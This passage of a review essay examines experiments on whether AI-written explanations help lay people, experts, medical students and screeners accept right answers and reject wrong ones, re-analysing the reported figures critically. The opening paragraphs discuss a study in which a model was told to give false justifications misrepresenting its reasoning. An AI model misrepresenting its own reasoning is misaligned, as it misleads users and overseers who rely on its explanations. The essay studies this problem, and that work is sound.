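It is also unclear what falsehoods participants could have detected. The model had been asked to lie about its reasoning, so the false justifications misrepresented its reasoning process, which readers cannot check. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they only assumed the supposedly honest justifications were accurate. In the ranking test, participants may have reacted to something simpler, such as reasons that had little to do with the article. Several said that irrelevant information made a response less trustworthy.

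Participants still ranked a false justification as more trustworthy than a response that gave no reasons but said the assistant had thought carefully. Some of them complained about this wording, so the response's low rank may reflect irritation more than a wish for reasons.

### Experts and lay readers

Readers who know more should be better at spotting false statements. Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared nine AI experts with eleven lay people they knew in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025). The explanations concerned programs that predicted whether someone would get a loan or develop diabetes. One version of each explanation was a fixed template filled in with the relevant information. An OpenAI model wrote the other, with instructions to use only the information supplied. Participants saw both versions side by side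 in 20 short dialogues and rated from 1 to 5 how accurate and grounded in the data the information was.

| Type of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay people: template | Lay people: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
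| How much each factor counted | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| **All types** | **4.54** | **3.82** | **3.59** | **3.79** |

Feustel and colleagues state that lay people rated the model's explanations as more accurate than the templates, while experts rated them as less accurate. The finding about experts is well supported. The finding about lay people rests on a difference of 0.20, which could easily be due to chance, because a difference at least that large would turn up 42% of the time if there were no real one. It is safer to conclude that the lay people did not notice a difference that the experts did.

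Lay people may have noticed the inaccuracy where it was greatest, in the explanations of how much each factor counted. For these, the model had to work from the data behind a bar chart. The researchers had reversed the chart's axis to make it easier for lay people to read, and the model sometimes misinterpreted the direction of the bars, even though the prompt explained it. Experts scored these explanations only 2.35. Lay people also scored them 0.63 lower than the templates, although this difference is not statistically significant. They still preferred the model's version overall.

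Raters within each group agreed very little on factual correctness. Agreement was 0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the lay people, where 1 would be perfect, even though the researchers included only the three raters in each group who agreed most. Agreement on whether an explanation fitted the dialogue was close to 0.5 in both groups. So the experts thought the model's explanations less accurate on average, but did not agree about which ones were inaccurate. The researchers did not count the errors independently, and a technical fault prevented some participants from seeing the charts. The study shows that expertise affects perceived factuality, but it does not show how closely either group's ratings match the truth.

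Lay people may also have doubted accurate explanations because these were stiff and technical. The templates presented the system's own data, so they should have been largely accurate, but lay people rated their factuality at only 3.59. They also found the templates much less coherent than the model's explanations, at 2.96 against 4.33. Doubting true explanations, like believing false ones, can make ratings track accuracy poorly.

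### Arguments for and against an answer

Raters' beliefs about the answer can be easier to interpret than their opinion of the explanation, because the answer can be checked against a key. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations, and selected the right answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of these answers. The bedroom was the right answer to one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for it on the grounds that a bedroom is a private space, and against it on the grounds that a bedroom is a communal space that many households share.

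Paid online participants gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. The scores without any argument come from an earlier study of the same questions, and the table's values for them are reconstructed from the changes that Palta and colleagues report.

| What raters saw | Social questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | General questions: right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
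|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's score by nearly half a point, much as GPT-4's explanations did in Ajwani and colleagues' study. Unexpectedly, an argument for a right answer lowered that answer's score. Palta and colleagues suggest that people do not expect anyone to defend the obvious. Readers who see an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may conclude that it is only plausible.

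The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers shrank in all three conditions with arguments. It was nearly two points for raters who saw no argument and about one point for those who read an argument for the answer. Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking a model to argue for several answers, to offset its tendency to pick only favourable evidence. Palta's last row is not encouraging, since raters who read both sides still told right answers from wrong ones less well than those who read neither. It is not quite a test of that advice, though, because both arguments concerned the same answer.

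Different people gave the ratings in the first row at a different time, which weakens the comparison with them. Reading any text might also make people more cautious and push their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Comparing arguments for and against avoids both problems. Wrong answers on social questions scored 2.81 with an argument for them and 1.85 with an argument against, so the content of the text affected the ratings. But nobody established which arguments contained false statements, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether those arguments were less convincing than true ones.

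### Fluency, tone and empty explanations

Readers who cannot check an explanation may judge it by how it sounds. Researchers most often suspect that fluency influences them, but the ratings only partly support this. In the study by Ajwani and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations scored highest for both fluency and factual correctness, but Claude's scored higher than ChatGPT's for fluency and lower for correctness. The lay people in Feustel's study found the model's explanations far more coherent than the templates, by 1.37 points, but hardly more factual. They evidently did not treat good writing as proof of accuracy, although participants often named fluency, tone and clarity as reasons for preferring the model's version. Neither study varied the fluency of an explanation while keeping its claims the same, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of fluency.

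Researchers have tested tone more directly, though with chatbot answers rather than explanations. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants who received the more conversational answers found them more credible.

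Liao and Sundar also tested a small warning icon, which did not reduce trust, and a button that let some participants verify the information. The button reduced trust only among those who clicked it, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. The experiment cannot show whether readers trust true answers more than false ones, because everyone received false information. A conversational style might raise the credibility of true answers by just as much, making readers more trusting but no worse at telling true answers from false ones.

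Two other studies of chatbot answers had different results on the effect of a friendly manner. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers, and that some users always check facts while others never do. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that politeness made them less susceptible to its errors. These results may not conflict, since a chatbot could have warmth, politeness or a conversational style without the other two, but they suggest that a pleasant tone does not always make people more credulous.

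In longer conversations, people can even give the wrong side higher ratings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people rated a model arguing for a conspiracy theory as more informative than one arguing against it.

Readers can also like an explanation that tells them nothing. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics using a program that recommended moves. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Some participants read useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Others read empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program had recommended the move. A third group got no explanation.

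Participants were about equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, but those who had read the useful ones did better on test puzzles afterwards. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations, whatever their quality, satisfy users more than no explanation. The empty explanations were true, so the experiment did not test hallucination, but it does show that satisfaction is a bad measure of content. Several of the studies above measured something close to satisfaction.

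*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, summarizes several earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In one, empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones. In another, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with a program's classifications. In a third, they raised trust only when readers thought a person, not a machine, had written them.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing readers with explanations known to be wrong, but its readers were language models. In the study, language models explained 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then judged how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw either the explanation written for that week, one written for a different week, or none.

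| What the judges saw | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The judges were almost as confident with an explanation of the wrong forecast as with an explanation of the right one, and neither kind made them significantly more accurate. The judges also had the data, so an attentive reader could have caught the swap by comparing the explanation with it.

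People might react differently from language models. When Palta and colleagues gave models the same task as their human raters, an argument for a right answer raised the models' scores but had lowered people's. Ajwani and colleagues tried three models as substitutes for their raters, and none of the models' scores correlated significantly with the raters'. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more easily reassured than their model judges were, because fluent text tends to influence people more, but they have not tested this. To repeat the experiment with people, they would only need to show them the existing explanations and ask whether each one is accurate.

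## Whether explanations help readers reject wrong answers

Someone can find a false explanation convincing and still reject the answer it supports, or recognize that the explanation is false and accept the answer anyway. Some researchers therefore record decisions instead of ratings. They show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, with or without explanations, and compare people's decisions with an answer key. This avoids the main weakness of the rating studies, where researchers usually hadn't established what was true. But the key covers only the answers, and few of these researchers counted the falsehoods in the explanations, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether readers believed those falsehoods.

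### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not work out the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw the answers in each of five formats. In one format, a model told to defend the answer wrote a one-sided explanation after the fact. If the answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, such an explanation must contain a false statement or a step that doesn't follow.

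| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

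(The paper's tables don't agree to the last digit. The acceptance rates for summaries, for instance, imply 57.5% correct judgements.)

Every format that Palod and colleagues tested widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. These results count against the paper's conclusion that both formats persuade readers without informing them, though the conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better.

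Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided format reduced false trust compared with bare answers, but in their table all four formats did. They suggest that false trust was highest for bare answers because those participants knew too little to tell right from wrong, but the other groups had the same limited knowledge and also saw explanations.

Their warning does hold in one respect, since readers who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Readers of the two-sided format accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also rejected more right answers than readers of traces did, by about the same margin, so the two formats tie for the most correct judgements.

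These results are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. The gap for traces is 15 points wider than the gap for bare answers, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points either way even if every judgement were independent. The experiment is too small to show whether traces inform readers, or to establish that arguments on both sides do.

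Participants also said how well they knew each problem. When they had no idea how to solve it, they judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, slightly below chance, and did better with every kind of explanation, up to 58.9% with a trace. When they said they knew the answer, they judged 80.0% of bare answers correctly but only 61.5% of those with arguments for and against. Few participants said they knew the answer, so the 61.5% figure is uncertain, but it may help explain why two-sided arguments failed in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. Their raters were answering commonsense questions, and when people already know the answer, a good argument for the wrong one can only make them doubt it.

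After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written without seeing R1's reasoning, and for 56.5% of the actual traces. Readers who found a trace helpful accepted the answer more often than those who found it unhelpful (86.7% vs. 35.6%), but judged it correctly less often (55.8% vs. 66.7%). It isn't clear whether finding a trace helpful led readers to accept the answer, since readers who already believed an answer may have rated its trace more favorably.

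### Why so many of the answers were wrong

Palod and colleagues selected R1's answers so that half were wrong, and several other researchers did much the same. Because the researchers chose the error rates, these experiments can show how readers respond to wrong answers but not how often a current model gives them.

The choice affects which format looks best, because two formats that tie when the AI is right 50% of the time can differ at other accuracies. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 95% of them right, and readers accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Readers of traces would accept 27 of the 50 wrong answers, and readers of two-sided arguments would accept 23. But the second group would also reject about 69 more right answers than the first. Somebody who accepted every answer would be correct 950 times, far more often than either group. This isn't a forecast, because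 real readers would probably come to trust such an AI more than Palod's participants trusted R1.

A small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, was more natural because it did not fix the error rate. Its 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In 48 attempts, ChatGPT's first answer was right 34 times and wrong 13 times, and once it gave no answer. In the end, participants agreed with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Their misjudgement rate was therefore 69%, worse than that of any group in Palod's experiment. But because ChatGPT was usually right, only 9 of the 42 answers they agreed with were wrong, a false trust rate of 21%.

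Selecting questions that a strong model gets wrong may also make the errors unusual, since these questions are likely to be harder than average and their wrong answers more tempting. If so, these experiments exaggerate how often people would accept an ordinary mistake. But as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will be tempting.

### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

Cohen and colleagues got opposite results from two kinds of problem. In the first kind, the solver chooses the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In one experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the image regions that had most affected another program's answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students'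 accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

A second experiment used separate groups of 20 students and ten puzzles, on which the AI was right six times. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% right. Those given a written explanation got 57.0%, and those given the probability that the AI assigned to each option got 60.5%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. The groups differed more in how often they corrected the AI's mistakes. Students who read explanations replaced 16.2% of its wrong answers with the right one, while students who saw probabilities replaced 37.5%.

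That contrast just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .055), and the groups differed in more than the format. Students in the explanation group saw Claude's answers, while those in the probability group saw answers from DCNet, a program trained on such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues also selected the ten puzzles for each group separately. As a result, the two groups' errors may not have been equally hard to spot. Claude also had trouble counting shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers supplied the counts in the prompt. Without the counts, its explanations might have contained more false descriptions of the picture, which could have made readers more suspicious or more confused.

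The second kind of problem came from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The solver reads a short argument and chooses an answer to a question about it. Each group again had 20 students, and the AI was right six times out of ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
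| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, students given explanations accepted many more right answers, recovered from many more errors, and scored well above the AI's 60%. The rise in accuracy is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people per group. The test for error recovery needs more caution because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

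Probabilities were the better aid on the puzzles, but they were useless to students here because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong option. Probabilities help readers catch errors only if the model gives lower ones when it is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that these explanations were much better than the ones for the puzzles because words suit verbal problems, while a reader has to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The instructions to the model may matter just as much. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every option and how it related to the argument, whereas Claude explained only its own choice for the puzzles. An LSAT student who saw the AI choose option B could therefore also read what it had written about the correct option, D. The LSAT explanations were closer to Palod's arguments for and against than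 to a defence of one answer.

The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. The LSAT result, already in that version, fitted the claim badly. The students' ratings did too. The first version called them a poor guide to performance, but on both tasks students scored highest with the format they trusted most. In the revision, the authors changed the title, dropped the claim and concluded that no single form of support was best for both tasks.

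### Similar questions, but no benefit

A much larger experiment with LSAT-style questions found no gain. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems with the help of a chatbot. They picked problems on which both of their models scored 5 out of 10, so a participant who always copied the chatbot would also have scored 5.

| What the chatbot showed | Model | Average score (of 10) | Score participants thought they had | Trust (1–5) |
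|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning, then the answer | GPT-5 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, with the answer behind a button | gpt-oss-20b | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The first two rows are the cleaner comparison because the model was the same in both. Summaries raised trust but did not improve scores. Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, and those who thought they had done well scored barely higher than the rest.

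Participants who saw full traces scored lower, but their group differed in three ways: they had a long trace to read, it came from a different model, and they had to press a button to see the answer. The button was meant to make people think first, and about a fifth described working out an answer and then comparing it with the chatbot's. More than a third mainly took their answers from the chatbot, including one who wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Others complained about the length, and some asked the chatbot for a shorter version. An average score can't show whether the traces led people to accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones.

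Several differences could explain why Cohen's students gained 24 points from explanations and these participants gained nothing. The students earned money for each correct answer, while Fernandes's participants could earn a bonus only by guessing their own score correctly. The students also had more to gain. When they saw only the AI's answer, they rejected more than a third of its right answers and did worse than the AI, whereas Fernandes's participants already beat the chatbot without seeing any reasoning. Finally, a summary follows one line of reasoning to one answer, while Cohen's explanations dealt with every option. This last difference would matter most to anyone designing a chatbot, but nobody has tested the two formats against each other on the same questions, so its role here is a guess.

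### Sources and visible contradictions

Outside experiments, people who check facts can usually look things up. In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either a language model's judgement and explanation or passages from a search engine. When the explanation was wrong, the crowdworkers relied on it too much. Si and colleagues advised against treating explanations as a substitute for reading the passages, especially where mistakes would be serious. The models are long out of date and each group had only 16 people, but the larger study by Kim and colleagues had similar results.

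After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. To get explanations for Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT to explain why those answers were correct.

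| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 51.5% |

The accuracy column averages the results for right and wrong answers. The gap in the first row is negative because these were trick questions, where the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was bigger for right answers, but that difference is not among the statistically significant effects that Kim and colleagues report, so the safest reading is that explanations made participants agree with Theta more often without much helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants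 who saw explanations still scored below the 50% they would have got by always agreeing with Theta.

Readers also rated how well Theta justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Unlike most ratings of factual correctness, these directly compare explanations of right and wrong answers, and they show no sign that readers could tell the two apart.

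Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This difference was statistically significant, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that an addition to an AI's answer can inform people. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. The researchers found the sources real, relevant and generally accurate, but the links that chatbots supply in daily use are often worse.

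Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, although each saw four answers with links. Those who clicked on a wrong answer's sources got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may reflect other differences between the two groups. Participants who opened a source for a wrong answer still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

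Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is just under half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, but people usually accepted these answers even though they needed no outside knowledge to see the contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and with only three of them, other differences between the questions may explain the gap. They propose that chatbots highlight such inconsistencies for readers. That would require software that finds them reliably, and it would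 not help with explanations that are false but consistent.

### Explanations written to persuade

If explanations mislead by being convincing, a more convincing style should do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Some also read an explanation in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or deliberately full of propaganda and fallacies. In the last style, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph", and said that any doubt about whether a certain pupil would pass was a baseless attack.

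Neither the style of the explanation nor having one at all made a measurable difference to accuracy. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was less certain for the persuasive style. The propaganda style did not increase it further, perhaps because readers found it ridiculous, but it did slow them down. An explanation written to persuade therefore does not necessarily raise acceptance, and a plain list of reasons may raise it more.

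Marusich and colleagues then separated GPT-4o's right predictions from its wrong ones. Without explanations, participants followed the right predictions more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate. Palod and colleagues described the same pattern but did not find it. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

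This experiment is more lifelike than the others because the researchers kept GPT-4o's accuracy close to its natural level on these data, roughly 70%, and participants learned after every choice whether they had been right. Even with twenty rounds of feedback, no type of explanation gave readers an advantage over people who saw only the prediction.

### Whether readers can check the explanation

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper about AI advice in general, argues that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, which could account for such mixed results. For example, people can check a path drawn through a maze in seconds, however long it would take them to find one. On this view, an explanation's fluency and tone matter less than whether it makes the answer to a hard problem easy to check.

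Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that explanations help readers reject wrong answers when they make the answers easier to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the answer, and a sentence about each option shows the reader where to look. A written account of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to compare every claim with nine panels. Theta's sources also helped most where people opened them.

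People can find errors in short explanations when they look for them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to simple problems and showed 50 people each problem in six formats. In plain step-by-step reasoning, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet slightly more participants preferred the format with the plan.

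Several conditions made errors easier to catch. The solutions had about four steps, and the question told participants that there might be an error. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the mistake in a faulty one. The false-alarm percentages are consistent with 2 and 5 cases out of 26, too few to rank the formats. Lim and colleagues do show that readers' preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check solutions.

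Other results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's proposal. Fernandes's participants had questions as easy to check as Cohen's, but summaries didn't help them. Anyone could have compared 213 million with 430 million, but most people still agreed with Theta. Being able to check an answer evidently helps only if people do check it, and a satisfying explanation gives them a reason not to. Kim and colleagues found that participants who had read an explanation were much less likely to want to ask Theta a further question. After a wrong answer, 27.6% wanted to if there was an explanation, compared with 65.3% if there wasn't.

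In Palod's study, explanations seemed to help participants even though the researchers had chosen people who could not verify the answers. This looks like an exception in the other direction, but the proposal concerns only whether readers can check a solution, and somebody who could never find an integral may still notice that one line doesn't follow from the line before. None of these experiments varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same, so they can't settle the matter.

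Checking the reasons given for a prediction may not help even a careful reader tell whether the prediction is wrong. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, one of GPT-4o's explanations said that a pupil had never failed a class, was rarely absent and hoped to go to university. Participants could confirm all of this in seconds from the table on the screen, but a pupil like that can still fail.

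## Medical students and professional reviewers given explained advice

In most of the experiments so far, people judged answers on subjects they had never studied in depth. Someone with medical training should be harder to mislead about a prescription. Training seems to help readers judge accuracy, since the experts in Feustel's study noticed a difference that lay people missed. However, a reader who doubts an explanation may still follow the advice.

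Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years. Each student read 15 short cases from a bank of exam questions and divided 100 points among five drugs, according to how likely each was to be the right one. The student then saw GPT-4o's recommendation and divided the points again. About half also read its reasons. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 62% on a preliminary test. The table shows the average share of points on the right drug after the advice, across 3,855 decisions.

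| GPT-4o's advice | Recommendation only | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Explanations mattered most when the student and GPT-4o disagreed. Students who started with the wrong drug and then got right advice put 74.6% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 88.4% with one. When students started with the right drug and then got wrong advice, the recommendation alone was enough to make many of them abandon their answer. This group left 35.7% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

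In their mathematical model, Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model's explanations are equally convincing whether its advice is right or wrong. They did not test this, because they did not measure how convincing the explanations were or count the false statements in them. They report that explanations moved students an extra 7.7 points towards the recommended drug when it was wrong and an extra 2.3 points when it was right, and conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. But students who already favoured the right drug had little room to move towards it, so the comparison is not a fair test.

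Half of the students saw GPT-4o's two most likely drugs with a probability for each, instead of a single recommendation. Explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating the uncertainty backfires, but the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4o gave wrong advice with an explanation, students who saw probabilities still put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation.

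### The accuracy at which explanations stop helping

Whether the explanations were worth having depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of its advice that is right, the average effect of adding explanations is

net effect = 6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*)

At 73% accuracy this comes to 4.6 − 1.3, a gain of 3.3 points. Gain and loss cancel when

*p* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 44%

On these figures, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong more often than right. This compares explained advice with bare advice, not with no advice, and assumes that students would respond in the same way to a much worse AI. It also gives equal weight to points lost and points gained. If losses counted double, the AI would have to be right 61% of the time for its explanations to break even.

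The estimates vary between drafts. Another draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 in the same experiment, which would reduce the net effect to 1.9 points and raise the break-even accuracy to 52%.

The average also doesn't show the large differences between students. Khanna and colleagues grouped them by how accurate their answers were before the advice and by how sure they were. The last two columns are calculated from the gains and losses.

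| Students' first answers | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Net effect at 73% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more sure | 5.0 | 5.9 | +2.1 | 54% |
| More accurate, less sure | 3.6 | 12.4 | −0.7 | 78% |
| Less accurate, more sure | 14.9 | 3.7 | +9.9 | 20% |
| Less accurate, less sure | 4.8 | 3.0 | +2.7 | 38% |

GPT-4o was not accurate enough for its explanations to help able but unsure students. However, the 12.4-point loss comes from an exploratory analysis and has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

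Explanations may also have raised scores simply by leading students to copy GPT-4o more closely. A student who put all 100 points on its recommendation every time would have averaged 73%. Students averaged about 71% with explanations and about 68% without them. When an AI is more accurate than its readers, even explanations that only persuade will raise the readers' average score.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. The smaller the gain from correct explanations, the closer to 100% a model's accuracy must be for that gain to offset the harm from misleading ones.

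### Screening real applications

Like many professional decisions, screening competition entries has no answer key. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied how people screened entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. It compared screeners who worked alone with two groups who had help from GPT-4. One group saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and the other also read a narrative giving its reasons. According to a seminar abstract from UMass Amherst, the study included 228 screeners, 48 entries and 3,002 pairings of a screener with an entry.

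*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from the latest version of Lane and colleagues' paper. Recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, judged against those of an independent expert panel. Adding narratives made screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel thought should advance. They also overrode wrong advice less often. Lane and colleagues attribute these effects to the narratives "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

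Wright gives no figures for these effects, so they cannot go into the break-even formula. Their direction is less favourable than in Khanna's experiment, where explanations raised the average. Also, a "wrong" rejection here means only that the panel disagreed, and reasonable people can disagree about which health project deserves a prize.

Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but Harvard Business School counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners, so the overall result could mostly reflect the non-experts.

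### Qualified doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when it comes without reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

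Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

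This trial had no group that saw the wrong diagnosis without the supporting text, so it cannot show how much of the harm from the wrong advice came from that text.

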